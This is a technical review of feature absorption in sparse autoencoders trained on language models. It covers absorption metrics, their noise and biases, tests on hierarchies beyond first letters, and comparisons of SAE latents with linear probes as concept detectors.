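Karvonen and colleagues timed the evaluation on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B. The absorption test took 33 minutes to set up and 26 minutes per SAE. The setup includes reusable work such as training the probes, so testing ten SAEs on the same layer would take just under five hours. Of the benchmark's eight evaluations, only RAVEL took longer per SAE. It tests whether latents can change one fact about a city or person without changing others.

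Chanin and colleagues prefer to require a silent main latent when testing whether absorption prevents an SAE from working as a classifier, and to include partial absorption when measuring how much absorption an SAE has overall. Neither choice exactly fits a detector with a threshold above zero, because a latent that fires too weakly to reach the threshold is a miss in practice but isn't silent. For such a detector, it makes sense to replace "zero" in the second step of the absorption rate with the detector's threshold.

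## What the scores show and how far to trust them

Chanin and colleagues measured the absorption rate in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, at layers 0 to 17. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They published these results as charts without exact values, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, puts the highest averages at about 0.35. In the worst of these SAEs, the main latents did not activate on roughly a third of the words that the probe classified correctly, and a single other latent took their place.

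### Width, sparsity, layer and letter

kubadvorak independently replicated part of this pattern on Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 latents at layer 12, finding an average first-letter absorption rate of 0.032. The rate fell about 13-fold, from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445, which is about 20 times as many active latents.

Chanin and colleagues saw no obvious trend in absorption across layers. Absorption varied widely between letters, and the letters with the most absorption differed from one SAE to another. A low average is therefore weak evidence that the latent for a particular letter is reliable. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists the standard deviation across letters among SAEBench's outputs, alongside the averages, and it is worth checking before relying on the mean.

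To see whether absorption was specific to Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the early layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They used an L1 penalty on both models, and TopK as well on Llama. Absorption appeared in all three groups, so it doesn't depend on JumpReLU or Google's training recipe, but there were too few of these SAEs to rank the methods.

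SAEBench is better suited to ranking SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven kinds, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 targets from 20 to 640. For each model, they trained all the SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, absorption scores got worse as width increased for every kind of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and improved as L0 increased. Standard ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty scored worse than all the other kinds.

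The increase in absorption with width is consistent with its cause. A word can absorb its first letter only if the word has its own latent, and a wider dictionary has room for more such latents. Undertraining could also contribute, because a dictionary with 65,000 latents was trained on no more data than one with 4,000. But the same was true of the Matryoshka SAEs, which barely got worse with width, so undertraining is unlikely to be the main explanation.

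Karvonen and colleagues also scored Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, on three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and absorption was still worse at larger widths. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that this trend should eventually reverse. According to the theory, a parent feature that splits as the dictionary grows should come back at a still larger width if the sparsity is chosen appropriately. The Gemma Scope results show no sign of this, but they don't refute the theory, since the reversal could require a larger dictionary or a different L0.

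The results on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, looked substantially different. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because small models represent concepts such as spelling less robustly, which would weaken every test that relies on labelled concepts. Absorption did appear in Qwen2 0.5B, which is only about three times as large, so it can occur in small models. But the trends in width and L0 come mostly from Gemma 2 models, and anyone working with a very small model should measure them again.

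### Choosing a width and an L0

Absorption falls as L0 rises, but part of that improvement comes from latents that fire more readily on everything, including words that start with other letters. Both absorption metrics are computed only on words that do start with the letter, so they don't penalize these false positives. A useless latent that fired on every token would have an absorption rate of zero, because it would never miss a word that starts with the letter. Chanin and colleagues found a milder form of this in Gemma Scope, where first-letter latents in high-L0 SAEs have high recall but low precision.

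A high L0 also makes the code harder to read. At an L0 of 445, a person interpreting one token has to look at 445 latents on average instead of 22. Karvonen and colleagues found that lower L0 often helps interpretability, while higher L0 improves reconstruction and reduces absorption.

| Goal | L0 that did best | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Least absorption | The highest values | Karvonen and colleagues |
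| Best F1 for first letters, layers 0–12 | About 25–50 | Chanin and colleagues |
| Best F1 for first letters, layers 13–25 | About 50–100 | Chanin and colleagues |
| A compromise across SAEBench's tests | 50–150 | Karvonen and colleagues |

An L0 between 50 and 100 is a sensible starting point for a model like Gemma 2 2B, but it shouldn't be treated as an optimum. Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimum from their averages, because the best L0 differs by letter. Rare letters such as Z had their best F1 at the lowest L0 available, while others did best at around 30 to 50.

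Setting L0 too low can also make an SAE learn the wrong features, and the usual way of comparing SAEs hides this. Researchers often plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the SAE with the lower error. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested this comparison on a toy model with known features. When L0 was below the true number of active features, a trained SAE mixed correlated features together and so reconstructed the data better than a dictionary made of the true features. Researchers relying on the plot would therefore have rejected the correct dictionary.

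The best dictionary width depends on the concept. Someone who wants a detector for a general concept should try a narrower dictionary first, since it has fewer specific latents that could absorb the concept. A wider one is worth the extra absorption when the concept is so specific that the narrow dictionary has no latent for it. A very narrow SAE also carries a risk, because its latents may mix in correlated features (the hedging problem). Whichever SAE looks best, the chosen latent should be tested on labelled examples, since these recommendations all come from averages.

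### Two metrics with opposite biases

The absorption rate misses partial and shared absorption, so it could exaggerate the benefit of a high L0. When more latents are active, the letter's direction may be spread over more of them. The rate would then fall because no latent exceeds the others by the required margin, even though the main latent still does not activate.

SAEBench's default settings err the other way by counting accidental overlaps with the probe direction as absorption. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that in a perfect dictionary, the main latent for S fires whenever it should and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the probe. Assume also that all the other active latents are unrelated to spelling, fire just as strongly, and point in random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions.

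With 100 latents active, the 99 unrelated latents have a typical cosine similarity of 0.02 with the probe, some positive and some negative. These overlaps roughly cancel in the reconstruction. But the score adds up only the positive ones, which come to about 0.9, compared with 0.6 from the main latent. On about half the words, the overlaps happen to leave the main latent with less than the activation's full projection, so the word passes the check and scores

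$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.6} = 0.6$$

The other half score zero, so the average is about 0.3. With 20 latents active, the same calculation gives about 0.12. So a dictionary with no absorption could get a substantial absorption score, and the score would rise with L0.

Real latents don't all fire equally strongly or point in random directions, so these numbers aren't estimates for any real SAE. But random overlap should still bias SAEBench's score toward looking worse at higher L0, and Karvonen and colleagues found that the score gets better. The ablation-based rate, which has roughly the opposite bias, also falls. A measurement error is unlikely to produce both results, so the effect of L0 is probably real.

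The size of the effect is much less certain, partly because "SAEBench absorption" can refer to more than one number. *Feature Hedging* lists the benchmark's feature absorption result separately from its "absorption fraction", which includes partial absorption. Random overlap could greatly inflate the fraction but would rarely produce a single latent large enough to count as full absorption. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both report the same measure.

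#### When the metrics disagree

kubadvorak looked for a case where the choice of metric changes the conclusion, and found one in capitalization. The concept was simply whether a token starts with a capital letter. The projection test asked whether one latent other than the main ones dominated the concept's direction, contributing at least three times as much as its rivals. It flagged about 12 percent of 130 candidate tokens, compared with 3 percent for a random direction. The ablation test flagged none of 727 tokens in Gemma 2 2B and none of 273 in Gemma 2 9B.

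The zero for capitalization is hard to dismiss, because Gemma 2 9B identified capitalized tokens with 91 percent accuracy and so could do the task. At the same layer and L0, the ablation test found absorption for spelling at a rate of 0.045. When kubadvorak made the spelling task harder and accuracy fell to about 90 percent, the absorption rate was still roughly 0.02 to 0.035.

kubadvorak concludes that the projection metric appears to over-report absorption. That is one plausible reading, and since the test required a dominant latent, SAEBench's looser defaults would presumably flag even more. But the ablation test may also be under-reporting. If several latents share the information about capitalization, as kubadvorak suspects, removing any one of them might barely affect the answer. The ablation test would then report zero even if the main latent missed many capitalized tokens. The evidence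 is also thin. The 12 percent comes to about 16 tokens, its confidence interval slightly overlaps the one for the random direction, and capitalization was the only non-spelling property with enough data.

The disagreement between the two tests matters less when the latent is used as a detector, because the user mostly needs to know how often it falls short, and recall measures that directly. Both tests start from tokens where the main latent falls short and look for what replaced it, so they are useful afterwards for working out why.

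#### The probe and the word "absorption"

Errors in the probe also affect both metrics. A probe learns the direction that best separates positive words from negative ones, which needn't be the direction that the model uses to write the concept. For example, if words that start with a certain letter are unusually likely to come from one language, the probe's direction may partly overlap with the direction for that language. Latents for the language would then appear to contribute to the letter concept. The ablation test offers some protection that the projection score lacks, because ablating such a latent would have to change the model's answer.

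Finally, similar-sounding results can describe different kinds of "absorption". Zhang and colleagues, who study general concepts that absorb specific ones, separate three meanings: whether the best dictionary contains only the parent, whether a child latent fires on a given input, and whether a latent has unexplained exceptions, as in the original work. In both their work and Chanin and colleagues', absorption increases with sparsity pressure, but different latents fail.

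### Noise between runs and between SAEs

If one SAE has an absorption score of 0.10 and another has 0.12, whether the difference means anything depends on how much the score changes when someone repeats the test and when someone retrains the same SAE.

In the May 2026 audit, Chanin studied both questions for other SAEBench metrics, but not absorption. Chanin ran each test five times on a fixed Gemma Scope SAE, with different random seeds. The standard deviation ranged from about 0.2 percent of the mean for the steadiest metrics to 39 percent for the noisiest. The standard deviation for absorption could fall anywhere in that range.

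The absorption score has several possible sources of noise, including the split between training and test words, the choice of examples in the prompt, and the sample of 200 missed words per letter. The rule for choosing main latents could amplify some of this noise. A second latent that raises F1 by 0.031 in one run is a main latent, but if it raises F1 by 0.029 in the next, it becomes a candidate for absorption. If that change moved a single letter's score from 0.1 to 0.5, the average over 26 letters would rise by about 0.015.

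The audit gives a formula that anyone can apply to absorption. Run the test five times on one SAE and find the standard deviation, $s$. If two SAEs are each scored once, their scores should differ by at least

$$t_{0.025,4}\, s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the usual 95 percent level. For instance, if $s$ is 0.005, a difference of 0.02 just passes. Averaging three runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to about $2.3\,s$, or 0.011. (Chanin's text says $1.6\,s$ for three runs, but that is lower than the formula gives.)

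This only covers noise in the test itself. To measure the effect of retraining, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, differing in one setting, with three random seeds each. Only 7 of the 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that could confidently be distinguished from chance, and four of those were basic measures of reconstruction. On several other metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed. If a paper trains each variant only once, the best score may reflect the random seed rather than a better variant.

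The same warning probably applies to small differences in absorption between similar SAEs. It applies much less to the trends with width and L0, because these are large and hold across many separately trained dictionaries. For example, kubadvorak's rates at the lowest and highest L0 differ by 0.117.

A steady score could still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked three SAEBench metrics against the true features of artificial data. One, spurious correlation removal, tests whether deleting a few latents can remove an unwanted association from a classifier. On that metric, a dictionary of the true features scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The absorption score needs the same test, especially since random overlap could give a perfect dictionary a poor score under the default settings.

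Retraining can also change which words an SAE absorbs, even if the average stays the same. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained from different seeds and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear. The latents that didn't reappear mostly responded to rare surface forms of text. Many absorbing latents, such as the one for "short", seem to be of this kind. Joseph Bloom, who supervised the original project, also guessed, replying to a commenter, that what gets absorbed depends partly on chance. If so, a list of the words that one "starts with S" latent misses can't be reused for another SAE, even one trained on the same data with the same settings.

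## Testing hierarchies other than first letters

Almost all of these scores come from spelling tasks. Spelling was a sensible place to start because a program can label every token and the model can output its answer as a single capital letter.

But spelling is an odd hierarchy. "Short", "silver" and "seven" have little in common besides their first letter, and a language model rarely needs that information. "Apple" and "banana" have much more in common, and a model presumably uses the concept of fruit often.

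The number of children a concept has also matters. Thousands of tokens start with S, and most of them have no latent of their own in a dictionary of 16,000, so the general latent always has many tokens left to fire on. Only seven words name the days of the week. If each gets its own latent, a general weekday latent has no tokens left to fire on, and the likely result is complete splitting. Absorption rates for letters could therefore overestimate or underestimate the rates for other concepts. kubadvorak's capitalization test, where ablation found no absorption, was already a reason to doubt that the letter results generalize.

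### What a new hierarchy needs

Each occurrence of a word has to be labeled in context, because the same word can have different meanings. "May" is a month in "the exam is in May" but not in "she may leave", so a month latent that doesn't activate in the second sentence is working properly. When Dalili and Mahdavi chose month detectors for a steering experiment, they kept "May" and "March" only where the context was a date.

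The activations also have to contain the parent concept, which is why both first-letter metrics leave out words that the probe gets wrong. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, no latent could reliably pick out the continent from a city's name alone at any dictionary size, so the study used the question "what continent is [city] in" as its input instead. A probe on the original inputs would have shown whether the continent was missing from the activations or the SAE had failed to isolate it.

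Finally, there have to be enough children, or the scoring rule hides the absorption it is looking for. Both first-letter metrics add a latent to the main ones if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. Suppose a weekday latent fires on every day except Monday, and a separate Monday latent has absorbed the concept there. If the days are equally common, the weekday latent has a recall of 6/7 and an F1 of 0.923. Adding the Monday latent raises F1 to 1, so it becomes a main latent, and the score records harmless splitting. With $n$ equally common children, filling one such gap raises F1 by

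$$\frac{1}{2n-1}$$

which exceeds 0.03 whenever $n$ is 17 or less. For the letter S, a latent that covers only "short" barely changes F1, so the problem doesn't arise.

### Ten concept families in GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi came closest to repeating the first-letter test on ordinary concepts. They used ten families of concepts, with 4 to 16 members each: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colors, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They collected natural occurrences of the members from the Pile, a large public text dataset, and trained a linear probe for each family on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They looked for main and absorbing latents using the same thresholds as their first-letter test.

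The table gives their results as percentages for dictionaries with 24,576 decoder columns and an L0 of 120, averaged over three training seeds. SASA is their own design.

| SAE | Letters, average score | Letters, full absorption | Families, average score | Families, full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7 | 22.8 | 52.7 | 25.0 |
| BatchTopK | 25.3 | 21.4 | 55.2 | 29.6 |
| Matryoshka | 37.5 | 35.0 | 46.4 | 25.2 |
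| SASA | 11.3 | 8.7 | 23.9 | 10.9 |

Absorption also occurs in hierarchies other than first letters. In the three ordinary SAEs, the main latents did not fire on at least a quarter of the family examples that the probe got right, while one other latent supplied a large part of the family's direction. This is about as common as absorption of letters in the TopK SAE. The average score, which also counts partial and shared absorption, was higher for families than for letters in all three SAEs. These numbers may well be too low, because every family has fewer than 17 members and the F1 rule would therefore have reclassified many clean cases like the Monday one.

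The family scores are also noisy. The TopK SAE's average family score had a standard deviation of 18 points across the three seeds, so its difference from BatchTopK may be due to chance.

The SAEs ranked differently on the two hierarchies. The Matryoshka SAE had the worst average score on letters but the best of the three ordinary SAEs on families. A researcher who chose an SAE by its first-letter score would have picked TopK, which had a worse average score than Matryoshka on families.

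In Gemma 2 2B, absorption falls as L0 rises, but in GPT-2 small the average family score rose with L0 in every SAE design. For BatchTopK, it rose from 48.8 percent at an L0 of 60 to 65.9 percent at 240. Full family absorption in the same SAEs fell slightly, from 30.0 to 27.2 percent, so the rise probably comes from latents that share the family's direction while a main latent still fires. That doesn't explain why BatchTopK's full absorption on letters nearly doubled, from 14.8 to 28.1 percent. Model size may be a factor, since GPT-2 small is about the size of Pythia-160M, where SAEBench's results also differed from those on Gemma.

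#### Letting one unit hold a whole family

Dalili and Mahdavi base Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders (SASA) on evidence that some concepts need more than one direction. In the language model Mistral-7B, the activations for the twelve months form a ring, and moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. An ordinary latent has only one output direction, so an SAE has to use different latents for different parts of the ring. If only one latent may fire for each month, halving the allowed error roughly doubles the number of latents needed.

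In SASA, the unit is a group of latents. The GPT-2 version has 4,096 groups of six. For each token:

1. The encoder computes six numbers for every group.
2. SASA measures the length of each group's six numbers as a vector.
3. It keeps the 20 longest groups and sets the rest to zero.
4. Each surviving group writes a combination of its six decoder columns, weighted by its six numbers, which can be negative.

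An extra penalty during training discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need.

This removes part of the reason for absorption. In an ordinary SAE, firing "weekday" and "Monday" together uses two latents. In SASA, one group can fire for every weekday and use its six numbers to indicate the day, which takes up one of the 20 places whatever the numbers are. The incentive still applies between groups, since a group for a specific concept can save a place by taking over the direction of a group for a general one. That may be why SASA's scores are lower but not zero.

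The comparison for families is uneven because Dalili and Mahdavi score a whole SASA group as one unit but score ordinary SAEs one latent at a time. A unit with six directions has more ways to cover a family, and with only 20 groups active, there are fewer other units that could absorb it. Their test of group width suggests that this difference matters a lot. In dictionaries with 12,288 columns and an L0 of 120, the average family score was 5.1 percent for groups of eight, 25.5 for groups of six, 36.0 for groups of four and 51.4 for groups of two. Ordinary SAEs scored between 50 and 52 percent in the same setting, so groups of two had no advantage over them.

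Wide groups might do better because the families occupy several dimensions, or because misses are harder to detect in a wide group. Both explanations are probably true. The first-letter scores are fairer because Dalili and Mahdavi scored SASA's individual columns. SASA still did better at an L0 of 120, but BatchTopK did better on both measures at an L0 of 60.

A separate test checked whether the units selected to detect a family also show which member is present. A simple classifier identified the member correctly 86.2 percent of the time using one SASA group, compared with 68.9 percent using up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE.

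Unlike the original absorption rate, the family score doesn't test whether the model uses the direction. A steering experiment in Mistral-7B provides some evidence that the model does use it. The prompts had the form "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". Removing the weekday group's directions at the first "Monday" cut the probability that a weekday name came next from 90.0 to 45.2 percent. Removing another group's directions left it at about 88 percent.

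SASA reconstructs GPT-2's activations slightly less well than ordinary latents do, and its groups were harder for a language model to describe. Predictions of a group's activity based on these descriptions were 83.2 percent accurate, compared with 86 to 88 percent for ordinary latents.

### WordNet families, and "absorption" in reverse

Another test, from *HiPACE* by Zhang and colleagues, uses WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns into hierarchies. Absorption usually means that child latents fire in place of the parent latent, but *HiPACE* uses the word for roughly the reverse, in which the children lose their own directions to the parent.

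The test is based on the threshold from their artificial hierarchies, $\lambda_c = \alpha^2 k/(k-1)$, above which coding the parent alone gives a lower loss than coding each of the $k$ children present. Here $\alpha^2$ measures how distinctive each child is. If it is 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and falls towards 0.25 as more are present.

With one child present, the denominator is zero, and no penalty is high enough to favor replacing "apple" with "fruit", because the replacement loses information and one latent fires either way. This is awkward for real text, where a token usually names one fruit. To get a threshold for a WordNet family, Zhang and colleagues used the number of children in the family instead of the number present at once, which they acknowledge is a modeling choice.

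The theory was tested on TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M. Each family's score was how well the SAE's decoder directions matched the family's shared direction, minus how well they matched the individual children. A high score means the SAE represents the parent better than the children. The theory predicts high scores for families with low thresholds, and so a negative correlation between threshold and score.

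The exact statistic for each layer was chosen on 50 families and then applied unchanged to new ones. On the new families, the correlation was −0.605 at layer 6 (75 families) and −0.914 at layer 11 (41 families). None of 500 sets of families with shuffled children produced a correlation as strong.

Fixing the method in advance makes this decent evidence of a real effect in the decoder, but it seems less clear what the effect is. The families used to develop the test had 4 to 10 children, so $k/(k-1)$ only varies between 1.11 and 1.33, and the correlation controls for family size anyway. Most of the remaining variation must come from $\alpha^2$, which measures how far the children's activations spread out around their shared direction. So the finding is roughly that dictionaries favor the shared direction when a family's members are similar. The theory predicts this, but it could also be true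 for reasons unrelated to the sparsity penalty. The shuffled families are a useful control, but they don't match the real ones on word frequency or on how similar the words are.

These correlations, though strong, give almost no evidence about whether latents fail to fire when they should, because they compare only decoder directions. In the four-feature toy model, the main latent's decoder direction matched the parent feature perfectly, but the latent failed to fire on a fifth of the parent's cases. *HiPACE* states that its theorem doesn't predict which members of a concept a latent will miss.

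Zhang and colleagues did run a preregistered test based on firing. They fed in the members of each family one at a time and checked how often the same latent fired most strongly. They needed a correlation of −0.6 or lower and got +0.41. They traced the wrong sign mainly to family size, since the same latent is more often the strongest by chance in a small family. After they corrected for this, almost no correlation remained. Even this test recorded only the strongest latent, so it would not have detected a parent latent that failed to fire.

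### Does the parent come back in a larger dictionary?

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports the most hopeful result, that large enough dictionaries recover parents and children together. The study measured firing, so its result shows more than the presence of the right directions in the decoder, which is all that recovery means in *HiPACE*.

It used two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. The TopK SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents. There were three hierarchies:

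| Hierarchy | Inputs | Parents and children |
|---|---|---|
| Word prefixes | 200,000 English words | 26 first letters and 216 two-letter prefixes |
| Geography | 69,182 cities | 6 continents and 87 countries |
| Species | 123,495 species | 499 groups, from kingdom down to genus |

For every category, the study picked the single latent and firing threshold with the best F1 on half of the data, then measured F1 on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, average F1 was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries. F1 falls when a latent misses true cases, so a dictionary whose general latents missed many of them should have scored badly.

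The clearest evidence on gaps comes from words that start with "a". The table shows the recall of the best "a" latent in the Gemini SAEs on words with each of four two-letter prefixes.

| Dictionary width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The middle row looks like typical absorption. At that width, separate latents fire on "ab", "ap" and "as" words, and their decoder directions include a good share of the general "a" direction. The study lists no such latent for "ah", and the general latent fires on every "ah" word. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* calls this pattern feature splitting, but it is absorption as the term is used here, because a general latent remains and fails to fire on some of the words it should cover. In the largest dictionary, most of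 these failures disappear, even though all four prefixes have their own latents.

The dictionaries differed in more than width. The smaller one could use 32 latents per input, and the largest could use 128. When the study gave smaller dictionaries 128 as well, the dip in the parent's F1 disappeared, so the tight limit on active latents was probably the main cause, as the theory of absorption would suggest. This limit grew with width in the embedding study, which may also help explain why its results conflict with those from Gemma Scope, where wider dictionaries absorbed more.

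The study's proof that parents return also depends on an assumption that real features may not satisfy. It considers the same trade as the proof in *A is for Absorption*. That trade works only if the parent is always strong enough, relative to the child, for the main latent's activation to stay above zero. The embedding study assumes that the child can be much stronger than its parent, so an absorbing latent would sometimes write too much of the parent. The theorem also allows as many active latents as the inputs need, so there is less to gain from saving one. Under these conditions absorption isn't inevitable. It isn't yet known whether a language model's features meet them, and the study suggests testing the residual stream next, since most absorption research takes place there.

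There are other reasons to be careful about applying the result to language models. The "a" example still tests spelling, though its children are prefixes rather than words. For geography and species, average F1 can't show which children a parent latent misses. The study also tuned each latent's threshold on labelled data, and a low enough threshold can count a parent latent's weak firings on some children as hits.

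### Images and proteins

Grandien and colleagues looked for hierarchies in SAEs trained on images. They used six SAE designs, with about 6,100 latents each, and three models, CLIP, DINOv2 and the multimodal Gemma 4. For Gemma 4, they used a late layer of the decoder and the tokens that represent image patches. They had no labels for the concepts, so they found parents and children by looking for latents that fire together. In most of the designs, a latent counted as another's parent if it was active at least 90 percent of the time the other was.

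This rule discards silent parents, so it can't be used to measure how common they are. If a parent didn't fire on half of its child's inputs, the rule would not count it as that child's parent. The embedding study has the same limitation. It found 114,762 parent and child pairs in its largest Gemini dictionary, but it only counted pairs in which the parent fired on at least 70 percent of the child's inputs. Latents can also fire together without forming a hierarchy. Cao and colleagues found latents that fire with a supposed parent but are unrelated to its concept, and one parent in the CLIP hierarchy grouped swimming pools and billiards under "pool".

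Grandien and colleagues measured whether parent and child rise and fall together when the child is active. If "tennis racket" fires strongly, "tennis" should too. The correlations were positive on average, but in every design, many parents fired more weakly as their children fired more strongly. They call this soft absorption. It resembles the partial absorption in the toy models, and it persisted in the SAEs designed to encourage hierarchies. The overall pattern was similar for all three models, which suggests that the cause is how SAEs are trained.

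But a negative correlation could have other explanations. Grandien and colleagues point out that an image can show an egg clearly without making it obvious that the egg came from a chicken. They also normalized the embeddings before training. When a vector's length is fixed, a stronger child leaves less room for the other components, including its parent, so the two would trade off even in a perfect dictionary. Testing whether the "tennis" latent fires on images labelled as tennis would be more convincing.

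Protein models would be good for such a test, because biologists have already sorted many proteins into families and superfamilies, and researchers are already training SAEs on these models. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) uses an SAE with 10,240 latents on a small version of ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. The paper mentions absorption as a reason for newer SAE designs but uses the basic ReLU design, which scored worst in SAEBench's absorption test on Gemma. If a latent for a protein family doesn't activate on one member, a biologist could easily mistake that for a fact about the protein.

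## How well latents detect concepts compared with probes

A latent can be a poor detector for reasons other than absorption, so an absorption score doesn't tell a user how far to trust it. Comparing the latent with a linear probe on the same activations gives the total shortfall. The comparison favors the probe, which learns from labeled examples while the SAE trains without them, so it is no surprise that probes usually win. What matters more is how large the gap is and what causes it. There are at least five possible causes:

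| Cause | What goes wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | More specific latents carry the concept on some inputs | Adding those latents to the detector recovers the missed cases |
| Missing feature | No combination of latents captures the concept | A probe on the SAE's reconstruction also does badly |
| Hedging | The latent mixes in a correlated concept | The latent fires when only the correlated concept is present |
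| Poor description | The latent tracks something other than what its description claims | A latent chosen with labeled examples does much better |
| Unsuitable threshold | Training sets the threshold to balance reconstruction against sparsity, not to detect the concept | Moving the cutoff improves the detector |

### First letters

Chanin and colleagues compared each first-letter probe with its best-matching latent in every Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The latents' average F1 was lower than the probes' in every SAE. The latents had high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0.

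Absorption can explain low recall but not low precision, because it only removes correct firings. If a latent never fires wrongly but misses a share $a$ of the true cases, its F1 is

$$\frac{2(1-a)}{2-a}$$

The absorption rates that kubadvorak measured would, on their own, lower a perfect F1 to 0.93 at an L0 of 22 and to 0.995 at an L0 of 445. Nearly all of the F1 shortfall at high L0 therefore has another cause, unless the measured rates there are far too low.

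These causes can combine, as they did for the S latent that Zhang, Lin and colleagues traced. Its F1 was about 0.77, and would have been about 0.86 if the latent had fired on every word that other latents absorbed. Absorption caused most of the misses but accounts for only about two fifths of the gap to a perfect F1, because the latent also fired on many tokens that don't start with S.

Tests on artificial data rule out two more explanations for the gap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the true feature closest to its decoder direction, so the scores don't depend on descriptions of the latents, and features without a latent don't lower the average. Their best SAE still reached an F1 of only 0.88, compared with 0.974 for probes on a somewhat different set of features. Stronger correlations between features lowered the SAEs' F1 slightly. More variation in the features' strengths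 lowered it for every kind of SAE, because weak firings are hard to tell from interference. Neither effect requires a hierarchy, so absorption probably doesn't explain the whole gap here either.

### Finding a latent by its description

People often find a latent by searching the automatic descriptions on a site such as Neuronpedia. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. For each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they took 500 concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and had a language model write passages expressing each concept. To make detection harder, some negative passages used a related word in a different sense. The supervised detectors were trained on 144 labeled passages per concept.

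The score was AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random positive passage above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Detector | Role of the labels | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the average positive and average negative activation | Finding a direction | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Finding a direction | 0.940 |
| Latent chosen with labels | Choosing a latent | 0.917 |
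| Word counts | Weighting words | 0.914 |
| Latent chosen by its description | None | 0.695 |

Using labels to choose the latent closed about nine tenths of the gap to the linear probe. So most of the gap came from using a latent that didn't match its description, and all the flaws of the latent chosen with labels, including absorption, lowered the score by only about 0.02. Wu and colleagues likewise attribute the poor result at least partly to the automatic descriptions, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

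Automatic descriptions of latents can be badly wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but whose automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

The *AxBench* result probably understates absorption, though, because a latent can detect a passage by firing on only some of its tokens. A latent that doesn't fire on "short" can still detect a passage that also contains "silver". Using labels to choose a latent can also avoid absorption, by ruling out latents that miss many cases.

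A latent can also have a high AUROC while missing many positives. Suppose it fires on a share $r$ of the positives and on none of the negatives. The positives it misses tie with the negatives, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is $(1+r)/2$. A latent with a recall of 0.6 would score 0.80, and a score of 0.917 could correspond to a recall of only 0.83. That latent would miss about 17% of positives, which is a large shortfall for a monitor that has to catch nearly every case.

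### Classifiers built on many latents

A detector can use more than one latent. A classifier that weights both the "starts with S" latent and the "short" latent can compensate for the absorption between them, but learning the weights requires labels.

In October 2024, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, described preliminary work at Anthropic on detecting harmful prompts about biological weapons. The researchers trained a classifier on each latent's highest activation in the prompt. It did about as well as a classifier trained on the raw activations, or slightly better, on synthetic prompts, but slightly worse on prompts written by people. It had a clearer advantage when the researchers translated the prompts into other languages or encoded them in formats such as base64, where it scored 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier scored 0.90.

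Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the same advantage across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines or identifying basketball players. For each task, they:

1. ran Gemma 2 9B on the examples and recorded the activation at the last token;
2. selected 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between positive and negative examples;
3. trained logistic regression on those latents; and
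4. compared it with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations.

They then asked whether adding SAE classifiers to the options would help someone who always picks the method with the best validation score. With plenty of balanced data, this person would pick an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse on average. Adding them also gave no average gain with few examples or unbalanced classes. In direct comparisons, SAE classifiers did no better than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test examples differed in kind from the training ones. Overall, SAE classifiers beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of the datasets.

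Kantamneni and colleagues suggest two reasons why Anthropic's result was better. It came from a single dataset, which may have been one of the few that suit SAEs, and its baseline was weak. The baseline used the highest value of each raw activation dimension across a prompt. Pooling this way makes sense for latents, but not for raw dimensions, because they have no particular meaning individually. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled latents this way on 60 tasks, the share that SAEs won rose to 19.6 percent, but it fell to 8.7 percent once the baselines included a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. They write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results repeatedly disappeared when they looked for a stronger baseline.

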